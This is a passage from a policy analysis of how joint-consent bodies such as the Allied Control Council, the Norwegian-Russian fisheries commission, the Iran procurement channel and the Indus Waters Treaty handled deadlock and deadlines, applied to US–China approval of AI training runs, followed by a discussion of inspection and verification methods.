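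Nickolay Mladenov, the United Nations envoy, however, called the deal an important step towards preserving a two-state solution if the parties fully implemented it. General Yoav Mordechai, who signed for Israel, said it proved that the two sides could reach agreements when they discussed the substance directly, according to BICOM. Gidon Bromberg of EcoPeace Middle East, an environmental group with Israeli, Palestinian and Jordanian offices, welcomed it in principle but noted that the details weren't yet public.

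Israel had several reasons to settle. Desalinated seawater would soon cover about two-thirds of its domestic consumption, so groundwater from the West Bank mattered less. The deadlock was also harming Israelis. By one count, West Bank households and businesses produced 66 million cubic metres of waste water in 2015, and plants partially treated only about ten million of that. Some of the rest flowed downstream towards Israel. This pollution is the closest parallel in the water case to an AI accident that hurts both countries, and it gave the stronger side a reason to let the weaker side build. Israel may also have wanted a success to contrast with an international peace conference that opened in Paris on the same day.

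The committee met on 16 May 2017, but it decided on no projects and set no schedule for further meetings. In July the United States announced a separate deal under which Israel would sell another 32 million cubic metres of water to Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Israel kept its control over how much water Palestinians could pump themselves.

It is not clear whether the committee has met since October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. Donors still support Palestinian water projects, including a €31.7 million sewage scheme near Jenin (*EU-backed wastewater plan pledges new lifeline for Palestinian agriculture*, The Brussels Times).

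In February 2026 Israel's security cabinet gave the Civil Administration enforcement powers in Areas A and B, where the Palestinian Authority had run civil affairs since Oslo, and put it in charge of water resources. NEWSru.co.il's *Кабинет министров утвердил расширение контроля Израиля на зоны "А" и "B"* reported that this was the first time since the Oslo agreements that the Palestinian Authority had lost powers transferred to it. The Russian-language Israeli news site attributed the water decision to large-scale theft by Palestinians and accused the Palestinian Authority of ignoring the theft. If Israel carries out the decision in full, its officials will be able to act against a Palestinian well almost anywhere in the West Bank, whether or not the joint committee approved it.

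## Which rules have kept other joint-consent bodies working or brought them to a stop?

The Joint Water Committee had no deadline, and when its members disagreed, each side kept the water it already had. Other rivals have written different rules for joint decisions, and five cases show how much those rules matter: the council that governed occupied Germany, an Arctic fisheries commission, two bodies that screened exports to Iran and Iraq, and the treaty system for the Indus rivers. These cases stand out because each relied on a distinctive rule. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often joint consent succeeds in general.

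### When deadlock leaves each side free at home

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France divided it into four occupation zones, each under a commander-in-chief. The four commanders formed the Allied Control Council. Each had supreme authority in his own zone, and they shared authority over "matters affecting Germany as a whole", according to the four-power *Statement by the Governments of the United States of America*, reproduced in the archive of the peace organisation SCI. The 1944 agreement that planned the Council, published by the European history archive CVCE, required it to meet at least every ten days and to decide unanimously.

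Any commander could therefore block a joint decision, but each kept running his own zone under his government's instructions.

A member could also hold up the Council. At its first meeting, on 5 June 1945, the Americans, British and French were willing to discuss several questions. The Soviet commander, Georgy Zhukov, said the Council couldn't function until the armies had withdrawn into their assigned zones, and the meeting produced only the declaration, according to the US State Department's *Policy Toward Germany*. Western troops still held part of the planned Soviet zone. The British had earlier proposed keeping them there until Moscow settled some outstanding questions, so both sides were seeking leverage before the Council had decided anything.

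In November 1944 the planners also expected the Council to work through a central German administration, according to a drafting document published by the US State Department. No such administration existed by the time Germany surrendered. The Americans, British and Soviets agreed at Potsdam that summer to create some central departments, but France, which hadn't attended the conference, vetoed them in the Council. From then on, even a unanimous law depended on four separate commanders to carry it out.

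The Council did pass laws when no member had much to lose. It repealed Nazi legislation and, in February 1947, formally abolished the state of Prussia. It deadlocked over the economy, above all over how much Germany should pay in reparations and whether the zones should trade as one country.

The default made each of these failures tolerable. Britain and the United States merged the economies of their zones in January 1947 without Soviet consent. In March 1948 the Soviet commander, by then Vasily Sokolovsky, walked out of the Council, and it stopped governing Germany. Within three months the Western powers had introduced a new currency in their zones and Soviet forces had blockaded West Berlin.

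The unanimity rule didn't cause the Cold War, and the Soviet Union probably wouldn't have stayed in a body where three Western powers could outvote it. But because each power had a workable alternative to agreement, none had to give way. A joint body for AI would face the same problem if the United States and China both had to agree to shared safety standards but remained free to train at home. Either country could then block the standards and continue its training runs.

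### A whole year's decisions in one package

Barents Sea cod move between Norwegian and Russian waters, so neither country can protect the stock alone. The two began agreeing on catch quotas in 1976, during the Cold War, and have continued even though Norway belongs to NATO, according to The Moscow Times (2022).

Norway and Russia's joint fisheries commission settles a year's fishing terms in one negotiation. It sets total catches for cod, haddock, capelin, Greenland halibut and beaked redfish, then divides them between Norway, Russia and other countries. The delegations also swap quotas, including quotas for stocks that only one of them owns, and decide how much each side may fish in the other's waters, according to the Norwegian government's *Norwegian–Russian fisheries negotiations to be held in December*.

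This gives each delegation several things to trade. A delegation that dislikes the cod limit might accept it in return for better access to the other country's waters, and one that blocks the limit puts the rest of the year's bargain at risk. If the talks failed altogether, each country could still fish in its own zone, but both would be taking from the same stock without a common limit. That is a worse alternative to agreement than the commanders in Germany had.

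The arrangement continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two countries agreed on quotas as usual in October 2022. Other European countries had closed their ports to Russian vessels, but Norway kept a few open to Russian fishing boats to avoid endangering the agreement. It also exempted fisheries cooperation from its sanctions against Russia, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Finalized the fisheries agreement between Norway and Russia for 2026*.

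Norway went further on 7 July 2025, when it followed the EU in imposing sanctions on two major Russian fishing companies, Norebo and Murman Seafood. Moscow summoned the Norwegian chargé d'affaires and called the measures a "gross violation of bilateral agreements", according to ArcticToday's *Norway, Russia reach agreement on Barents Sea fishing quotas*. Russia's fisheries agency also issued a warning, and some feared a complete breakdown before the autumn round, according to the trade magazine The Grocer.

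The delegations still reached a deal for 2026, though in overtime, according to High North News' *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2026*. The Norwegian government's *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026* (2025) announced it on 18 December, two weeks before the new quota year began. The January deadline probably helped, since without a deal both fleets would have started the year with no shared limits.

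The Barents Sea cod quota for 2026 fell by 16% to 285,000 tonnes, the lowest since 1991. SeafoodSource's *Norway, Russia agree on Barents Sea quotas for 2026* describes this as a compromise between two figures, one of which was the 269,550 tonnes from the two countries' joint scientific working group. The final quota was about 6% above the scientists' figure, so the compromise put more pressure on the cod stock than that figure would have. Two governments arguing over a safety limit for training runs might also settle on a figure between their positions, and people in countries with no say in the decision would bear some of the extra risk.

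Russia has since suspended its participation in working groups under the commission, according to High North News' *Russia Downscales Parts of Fisheries Cooperation*. If the suspension extends to joint scientific work, later rounds of talks will be harder because the delegations will have no common figure to start from.

The commission's rules only partly explain its long record, since both countries also want cod to catch next year. But its annual package would be fairly easy to copy for training runs. If Washington and Beijing approved a year's runs together, neither would have to approve the other's runs now and hope for approval of its own later. Laboratories would have to describe their runs up to a year in advance, though, so a package every three or four months might suit them better.

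### A deadline that turned silence into consent

The closest precedent for an application process comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015). Iran still wanted to import equipment with ordinary industrial uses that could also help a nuclear programme, so the deal created a "procurement channel" to judge such sales one by one.

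An exporting country submitted a proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to a Procurement Working Group. Iran and the six powers each had a seat there. An EU official coordinated the work without taking part in the decisions. The procedure appears in EEAS's *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service:

1. Each member had 20 working days to approve or reject the proposal. Any member could ask for ten more.
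2. If all seven approved, the coordinator recommended the sale to the Security Council at once. If nobody had objected after 30 working days, the coordinator recommended it anyway.
3. A single objection was enough to block the sale. Two members could then ask the Joint Commission, the deal's main governing body, to look at it again within ten working days.

The Joint Commission decided by consensus and the objecting country was a member, so during the review the other members could try to change that country's mind but could not overrule it. However, silence counted as approval.

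The review period began only once the proposal contained the necessary information, such as what the item was, who would use it and where, and a signed statement from an Iranian authority. The working rules in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) also let members send the coordinator their reasons for a refusal and any questions relevant to a second application. The coordinator would forward these to the applicant through the Security Council. Members didn't have to give reasons, but an applicant who received them knew what to fix. The group wouldn't give preliminary opinions, so an exporter could find out whether a proposal would be approved only by applying.

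By June 2021, five countries had submitted 52 proposals. The channel had approved 37 and refused five, and the applicants had withdrawn ten (Byrne Nason, 2021, *Letter dated 24 June 2021 from the Security Council Facilitator*). The channel therefore approved 88% of the proposals it decided on. Some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal. If all ten did, about 29% of the 52 proposals failed.

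A proposal took 50 calendar days on average. When there was no second review, the rules gave the coordinator 35 working days, or seven weeks, to pass on a recommendation. The deadlines seem to have held fairly well, with members using most of the time they had.

The number of applications to the Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel changed much more than the rules did. The channel had received 16 proposals by mid-June 2017, ten of them in the first five months of that year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*. The working group reviewed 13 proposals in the first half of 2018 (UN Security Council 2018). President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. In the second half of 2020, the group reviewed just three, all from one country (UN Security Council 2020).

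Only one more proposal arrived in the first half of 2021. Frazier (2023), in *Letter dated 14 December 2023 from the Security Council Facilitator*, gave the same totals two and a half years later. The working group still kept meeting. By May 2025 it had met 99 times, including five in the previous six months, and had no proposals to review, according to Sekeris (2025), in *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*.

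The channel fell out of use because Washington had restored its own sanctions on trade with Iran, not because applications were refused. A company with the working group's approval could still face American penalties, so few exporters had a reason to apply, even though the deadlines worked as designed. The United States had given up its vote in the group, but its sanctions gave it a stronger veto. Iran's UN ambassador complained in December 2020 that these sanctions had made the benefits of the deal "almost completely inaccessible".

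The notification process stayed in use longer than the approval process. Exporters of some equipment for light-water reactors, which are relatively hard to use for making weapons material, didn't need approval and only had to notify the Security Council. The Council received seven such notices in the first half of 2021. In the second half of 2025, it received six notices for nuclear activities that needed no approval, but no new proposals for approval.

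Treating silence as consent can also cause disputes over whether anyone has objected. In August 2019 Russia asked the Security Council to permit an export to Iran under a separate rule for missile-related goods. Three Council members asked for the proposal to be denied, and the diplomat handling it told Russia that the proposal had failed. Russia replied that the Council had approved it because nobody had made a formal objection by the deadline. Russia was still asking for a correction in June 2021. Byrne Nason, who had taken over the diplomat's role by then, drafted a reply explaining that she couldn't issue a correction and circulated it under another no-objection procedure, but a Council member objected.

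A rule for training runs would therefore have to specify who must object, in what form, and by what time. If the two governments discovered only after a run had started that they disagreed about these requirements, the laboratory would have to either stop partway or finish despite a protest.

The Iran deal reversed another default. If a party complained to the Security Council of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China, which could normally veto sanctions, couldn't block their return this way because Britain or France could veto the vote to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started the 30 days on 28 August 2025, and the Council adopted nothing before the deadline, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). China, Iran and Russia rejected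 the result, calling the move void and saying that all of Resolution 2231 had expired that October.

### Holding a contract without refusing it

The UN committee on Iraq sanctions shows what can happen without a deadline. The Security Council set it up under Resolution 661 after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and every country on the Council had a seat. From December 1996, the "oil-for-food" programme let Iraq export oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods (Congressional Research Service, 2003). A member with doubts about a contract could place it on hold indefinitely without formally refusing it.

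UN News' *Iraq* reported that in one week in May, before the Council changed the system, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and placed another 24, worth $238.4 million, on hold. One electricity contract made up $147 million of the new holds. Contracts worth about $3.7 billion were then on hold. At that week's pace, releasing them all would have taken about 88 weeks, even with no new holds.

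Members usually said that a contract lacked technical specifications or that the goods might also have a military use. The new holds that week included diesel locomotives. These concerns could be sincere, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and, with UN inspectors out of the country since 1998, nobody could easily check where a shipment ended up. But the United States, which placed most of the holds, lost almost nothing by waiting, while Iraqi civilians went without new power stations. American officials were probably more likely to be blamed for releasing a pump that was misused than for holding up a harmless one.

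The Council changed the default on 14 May 2002 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1409, with a revised Goods Review List of items that could have military uses, although Syria had strong reservations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). Before this, members could hold any shipment except humanitarian goods approved in advance. Now they could hold only items on the list, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. UN weapons experts checked each contract against the list, and goods not on it could go ahead without the committee's consent.

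GAO expected civilian goods to arrive faster and in larger quantities. In its annual report (UN Security Council, 2003), the committee said the change eased the flow of humanitarian supplies while tightening control over dual-use items. The new rules had been in force for only ten months when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, too short a time to judge how well they would have lasted.

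The list gave no protection against dangers it wasn't written for. GAO pointed out that the resolution did nothing about oil smuggling or illicit trade. Iraq also manipulated the programme's transactions. In June 2005, a US House subcommittee held a hearing on the sanctions committee's role (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program*, 2005).

MIRI's whitelist forbids a new AI technique until both governments accept it, so either government can keep the technique out of use with a veto. Under a rule like the one applied to Iraq after 2002, laboratories could use the technique without review until both governments agreed to list it, and a veto would let them continue.

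The Iraqi rule seems safer for goods such as pumps than for AI training. Officials knew roughly which goods could help to make a chemical weapon, but developers often don't know what a new training method will produce until they try it. The methods that nobody has thought to list may be the ones that most need further review.

### Sending the dispute to an outsider

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960. It gives India three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which reach Pakistan through territory that India controls. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if they meet design rules, such as limits on how much water a plant can store. The treaty survived wars in 1965 and 1971.

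Pakistan can object to the design of these plants, but it can't veto them. Two commissioners, one from each country, first try to settle the objection. If they can't, either country can take it to an outsider. A neutral expert, usually an engineer, decides technical differences, and a court of arbitration decides legal disputes. Because the objecting country has to persuade someone else, it can't block a project for no reason.

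India and Pakistan have disagreed for years about Ratle, an Indian hydroelectric plant on the Chenab, and they now also disagree about who should settle the dispute under the Indus Waters Treaty. On 13 October 2022 the World Bank appointed Michel Lino as neutral expert, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*. Pakistan had asked for a court of arbitration instead and got one as well. India calls that court "illegally constituted" and says technical questions should go to the neutral expert first, without a parallel case, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*.

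In April 2025, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. The proceedings before the neutral expert and the court of arbitration both continued. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026) announced a revised timetable for the neutral expert's case. The court of arbitration issued an award on general questions in August 2025 and another on 15 May 2026 about how much water hydropower plants may store. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance, India rejects latest arbitration award* (2026) reports that India called the second award "null and void".

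In its latest award, made public on 31 August 2026, the court decided unanimously that India couldn't lawfully suspend the treaty and that the treaty remained fully in force. India rejected this award too, The Wire reported in *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*. The court also restricted some concrete work at Ratle until shortly after the neutral expert's final decision. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) gives July 2027 as the expected date of that decision, four years and nine months after his appointment.

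Meanwhile, India could keep building. A case document from the Permanent Court of Arbitration quotes a complaint, based on Indian press reports, that work at Ratle had sped up after the suspension. Delay at Ratle helps the side that wants to build, whereas delay in the Iraq committee harmed the side that wanted to import something. This is because the dam becomes harder to change with each month of construction.

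Adjudication still helped Pakistan, the weaker, downstream party. Pakistan got a clear legal ruling and an order for a partial halt, neither of which it could have won from India by bargaining. But a ruling can't delay construction if the stronger party doesn't recognise it.

An adjudicator for training runs would have to be much faster, since a run may last only a few months. The two governments could choose a standing panel in advance and give it, say, three weeks to rule. Giving the panel a standard to apply would be harder. An engineer can check a dam against written limits on its design, but MIRI's draft doesn't list acceptable grounds for refusing a run. Outsiders could more easily answer narrower questions, such as whether an application was complete or whether a planned run was larger than the laboratory had admitted.

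### The five bodies compared

| Body | What needed consent | Default without agreement | Time limit | Power gap | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Control Council | Decisions for Germany as a whole | Each commander acts alone in his zone | None for decisions | Four powers, each in control of its own zone | Some joint laws; stopped in March 1948 |
| Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission | Yearly quotas and access to waters | Each country fishes its own zone without a shared limit | In practice, the start of the quota year | Russia far stronger militarily, but both need the same fish | Quota deals since 1976, including one for 2026 |
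| Iran procurement channel | Sales of goods with possible nuclear uses | Silence approves; one objection refuses | 30 working days, plus up to 15 for a second review | Iran under sanctions facing six powers | 37 approved, 5 refused, 10 withdrawn; hardly used after 2020 |
| UN committee on Iraq | Nearly all imports; from 2002 only listed items | A hold blocks the contract; from 2002 unlisted goods go ahead | None for holds before 2002 | Iraq had no vote | About $3.7 billion on hold in one week before the reform |
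| Indus Waters Treaty | None needed, but Pakistan can object to Indian plants | An outsider decides, and building can continue meanwhile | Ratle decision due almost five years after the expert's appointment | India upstream and stronger | In use from 1960; India suspended it in April 2025 |

The rules had most effect on routine decisions. A deadline kept sales to Iran moving, while contracts for Iraq piled up without one. But no rule kept a powerful member from leaving when it had a better alternative. The United States left the Iran deal, India suspended the Indus treaty, and the occupying powers in Germany stopped governing it jointly. Norway and Russia have kept their fisheries commission going so far, probably because neither has an alternative to fishing in the Barents Sea.

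These comparisons are rough because the bodies differed in much more than their rules. The Iran channel might have approved fewer sales if the six powers hadn't already agreed that Iran could buy such goods. Its 88% approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how often China would approve an American training run.

### One application under two rules

Suppose an American laboratory applies on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. China has 30 working days to reply and can refuse outright. By 12 April, six weeks later, it has not replied.

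If silence means refusal, the laboratory can't start. It can use its chips for smaller jobs, but it still bears nearly all the losses from the delay. China loses nothing until it wants approval for a run of its own. China also doesn't have to give a reason, so the Americans can't tell whether its experts have found a danger, are short of staff, or have orders to stall.

If silence means approval, the laboratory starts on 13 April. The delay can't exceed six weeks unless China objects, so China now has to act in time. It has to employ enough experts to read the file, and to stop the run it has to object openly and risk a refusal in return. If its experts miss something, an accident may harm both countries and many others.

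| | Silence means refusal | Silence means approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of delay | Mostly the applicant, for as long as the approver likes | The applicant for six weeks; the approver has to finish its review in that time |
| What happens if a safe run gets no answer | The applicant loses the run, and the approver keeps its position | The run goes ahead, and the approver loses ground |
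| What happens if a dangerous run gets no answer | The run doesn't start | Both sides and other countries face the accident |

The better rule depends on the fraction *p* of unanswered applications that are dangerous. In the earlier bargaining example, a run was worth 7 to the two sides together before subtracting losses from accidents. Suppose a dangerous run instead leaves them *L* worse off. Approval by silence is then better for the two sides together only if 7(1 − *p*) > *pL*, or *p* < 7/(7 + *L*). If *L* is 93, fewer than 7% of these runs can be dangerous. If *L* is 693, the limit is 1%.

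The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why a rule that suits machine tools may not suit frontier AI. One bad sale to Iran would have added a little to a programme that inspectors were watching. A training run might do irreversible harm, so even a small chance of missing a dangerous one favours treating silence as refusal.

Applicants could also exploit approval by silence. A government might submit twenty applications just before a long holiday in the other country, though a limit on the number of pending applications would help with this. It might also leave out the most important detail. The Iran channel's rule that the review period starts only when the file is complete would help with that, but the approver could abuse the rule by always asking for one more document, so someone else would have to decide when a file was complete.

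A determined rival government could defeat the deadline more simply by sending a standard refusal to every application on the day it arrived, because approval by silence protects applicants only from neglect and quiet stalling.

An agreement could combine the two rules by treating silence as approval for runs no larger than those both countries had already completed without trouble, and as refusal for anything larger. Many routine applications would then clear quickly, but a rival could still stall the largest runs, which it has most reason to do. To discourage this, a government that missed the deadline on one of those runs would get no decisions on its own applications until it answered. A missed deadline still wouldn't allow a dangerous large run to start, and stalling would also delay the approver's own laboratories if they had runs waiting.

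## What must each side be able to check before it can say yes?

An approver with thirty days to answer has to check in that time whether the declared run is what the applicant claims, whether the run is safe enough, and whether the applicant is also doing undeclared runs.

Doing well on one of these doesn't make up for failing on another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that a government planning to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to get caught. If inspectors could spot a false declaration 90% of the time but an undeclared run only 20% of the time, a rival should expect them to catch a determined cheat only about 20% of the time.

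### How good does an inspection have to be?

Suppose the applicant pays enough to leave its rival 1 better off if the run is safe, as in the first bargaining example. The rival loses 30 if the run is dangerous, and it puts the chance of danger at 10%.

Without an inspection, the rival's expected payoff from consenting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.1, so it refuses. It would consent only if it put the chance of danger, *q*, below 1/31, or about 3.2%, because only then is 1 − *q* greater than 30*q*.

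Now suppose inspectors examine each run first. They catch 80% of the dangerous runs and raise a false alarm over 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 applications, they would report:

| | Alarm | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous runs | 8 | 2 |
| 90 safe runs | 9 | 81 |

The rival refuses the 17 runs that raise an alarm. Of the other 83, two (2.4%) are dangerous, so it consents to all 83. It gains 81 from the safe runs and loses 60 from the dangerous ones, leaving it 21 better off than if it had refused everything.

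If the inspectors caught only 60% of dangerous runs, four of the 85 runs with clean reports (4.7%) would be dangerous. The rival would then refuse every run, even those with clean reports, so the inspection would make no difference. With these numbers, a clean report is enough for consent only if the inspectors catch more than 73% of dangerous runs.

The required detection rate rises quickly with the stakes and the rival's suspicion. If the harm to the rival from a dangerous run were 300 instead of 30, inspectors would have to catch more than 97% of dangerous runs. If the rival initially believed that 20% of runs were dangerous, inspectors would have to catch 88%. False alarms also raise the required rate. Inspectors who wrongly flagged half of all safe runs would have to catch 85% of dangerous ones, because fewer safe runs would go ahead to offset the dangerous ones they missed.

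Two mediocre inspections can be better than one good one. Suppose ten of every hundred proposed runs are dangerous. Two separate teams each catch 60% of the dangerous runs and raise false alarms over 10% of the safe ones, and the rival consents only if both teams find nothing wrong. On average, 1.6 dangerous runs and about 73 safe ones would get through, so the risk after two clean reports would be 2.1%. The rival would come out about 25 ahead. The applicant would lose 17 safe runs, up from nine with a single inspection. This works only if the teams make different mistakes, so a second team using the same tests would add very little.

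### Is the run what the applicant declared?

Before a run starts, the declaration is only a plan. Inspectors can read the code and data, as MIRI's draft requires, but they also have to confirm later that the chips followed the plan. One way is to repeat small parts of the run. The developer records the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors then choose a few segments, and a data centre that both sides trust runs them again to see whether the results match. This takes much less computing than the original run. Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft, and Thiergart estimated that this method would take one to five years to get ready (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

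Other methods monitor the chips from outside. Devices on the network cables could sample the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the chips were drawing about as much power as the declared run required. Engineers could add both to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with each.

Chips could also keep signed records of their own work, which would give inspectors the most information. But companies haven't designed today's chips to resist tampering by a hostile government that owns them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is about a sixth of what Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026, so two governments that badly wanted an agreement could probably afford it. The cost may be higher now, though, since companies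 have installed many more chips. Spending on research has been tiny by comparison. Donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for work on one promising family of devices.

The easiest source of information is the staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government that wanted to misdescribe a run of that size would need many of them to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. This needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work in a country that watches its scientists closely, and it will become less effective if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

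### Is it safe enough?

Even a finished model is hard to judge. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart warned that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, may overlook whole categories of danger, and can't reproduce all the conditions it will meet in use. Joint approval is harder still because the model doesn't exist yet when the application arrives.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that a language model's average prediction error falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. A laboratory can therefore do several small runs and estimate in advance how far a large one will reduce the error. But an approver can't tell from that estimate whether the model will be able to design a pathogen or get around its operators' controls.

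On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. In June it released a version with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The discovery helped Anthropic decide who should get access, but it came only after Anthropic had trained the model. A foreign approver of the training run would have needed the same information months earlier.

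Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wrote that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. An approver in the summer of 2026 could therefore check a run's size, data and methods beforehand, and how the developer's earlier models had behaved, but could not test its main concern, which was whether the new model would be safe.

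The developer could instead submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart describe four arguments that such a document might make:

- The model won't be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards around the model will prevent one.
- The model will behave well even though it could cause one.
- Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

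Before training, an approver would find the argument about safeguards the easiest to examine, because the developer can describe the safeguards in advance. The other arguments depend largely on how the model turns out. The approver would also need some assurance that the developer would use the safeguards as described, since they can be expensive and may rule out profitable uses.

Testing the model partway through training would help. Baker and colleagues list tests at regular intervals of training compute among the rules governments might want to verify. If a review of the plan and a test of the half-trained model each caught 60% of dangerous runs, and made different mistakes, together they would meet the standard in the example. The rival could then let the run begin, provided it had the power to stop the run at the halfway point, which MIRI's draft doesn't give it.

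Approvers would also have to check that the model they tested was the one the developer went on to use, since developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of the parameters taken at testing and at release, which would reveal any change without showing them the parameters. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method was one to four years away, mainly because they doubted that existing chips were secure enough to rely on against a government.

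### Are there runs that nobody declared?

An undeclared run could take place in a data centre that inspectors already know about. To check for one, inspectors can subtract the computing they have verified from the most the data centre could have done. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do at most about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If inspectors accounted for 95% of that, about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would remain, which is enough for a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not for one of 10²⁷.

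Accounting for the same 95% would be much less useful in the largest data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s could do nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about five weeks, so the unaccounted-for 5% of its yearly capacity would be enough for two hidden runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors would have to account for almost 98% of its capacity to rule out even one such run. As data centres grow, either the checks have to become more precise or the smallest run they can rule out gets bigger.

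Inspectors also need to know about chips at undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips themselves instead of searching for suspicious buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory onwards. The millions of chips already in use are a bigger problem, especially those smuggled into China.

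National intelligence agencies would probably fill some of the gaps. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. That is reassuring for the United States and China, which have large intelligence services, but less so for smaller countries that might join later.

These methods work best for very large runs. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft bans runs altogether. Runs that would need joint approval under the draft are smaller, so they would be harder to find. An agreement that required consent only for frontier runs would be easier to verify.

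Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the main methods would take to develop and put in place:

| Method | What it helps to check | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | All three questions | Under a year | Depends on how staff behave under pressure |
| Chip register and counts on site | Undeclared runs | Under a year | Foreign inspectors enter data centres |
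| Slow data links between groups of chips | Undeclared runs at known sites | Under a year | Hinders some permitted work, such as video |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeters | Undeclared runs | Under two years | Permanent foreign presence |
| Fingerprint of the tested model | Safety | One to four years | Current chips may not be secure enough |
| Repeating parts of a run | The declaration | One to five years | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
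| Chips that report their location | Undeclared runs | Two to four years | May need new chips |
| Secure processors beside the AI chips | The declaration and undeclared runs | Two to five years | Needs mass production and physical access |

The estimates assume that governments act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart said they had low confidence in most of the estimates. They rated the methods by how soon governments could use them, not by how often the methods would catch a violation, so nobody can yet say which combination would reach the 73% in the example.

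Most of the methods available soonest involve letting foreigners visit sites or question staff. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic because this access can replace technology that isn't ready. It is unclear whether governments would grant that access.

### What the inspectors learn along the way

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is a tradeoff between monitoring and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal things that make a country easier to attack. If no level of monitoring is both sufficient to show compliance and safe enough to accept, the two sides keep arming even though a limit would suit them both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors looking for banned weapons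 wanted to enter sites that also mattered to the survival of Saddam Hussein's government.

The bargaining example shows how this could stop a training run. After paying for consent, the applicant keeps a gain of 2. A safe run passes the better inspection 90% of the time, so applying is worth 1.8. If the inspection reveals secrets worth more than that, the applicant won't apply. The inspection has to catch at least 73% of dangerous runs to satisfy the rival and reveal secrets worth less than 1.8 to satisfy the applicant, and there may be no inspection that does both.

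A simple cap on the size of runs is much easier to check. Each side has to show where its chips are and that they aren't working together on a run above the cap. Engineers could help prevent such runs by dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with only slow connections between groups. The chips could still answer users' text questions, but they couldn't efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the equipment, without reading any code.

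Joint approval requires all of that, plus information about each run:

| What the rival would learn | Fixed cap | Joint approval |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are and how many there are | Yes | Yes |
| That no run is above the limit | Yes | Yes |
| When the next large run will start, and its planned size | No | Yes |
| Training methods and data | Not necessarily | Yes, at least its inspectors |
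| Safety plans and test results | No | Yes |
| How a half-trained model performs | No | Yes, if consent comes in stages |

The additional items are the ones that laboratories guard most closely. Baker and colleagues note that a list of data centres is of limited use to a competitor, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A model's parameters and training methods, by contrast, are valuable in themselves. A rival could also read an application, learn the laboratory's plans, and then refuse approval, so that the applicant would have revealed its secrets and received nothing in return.

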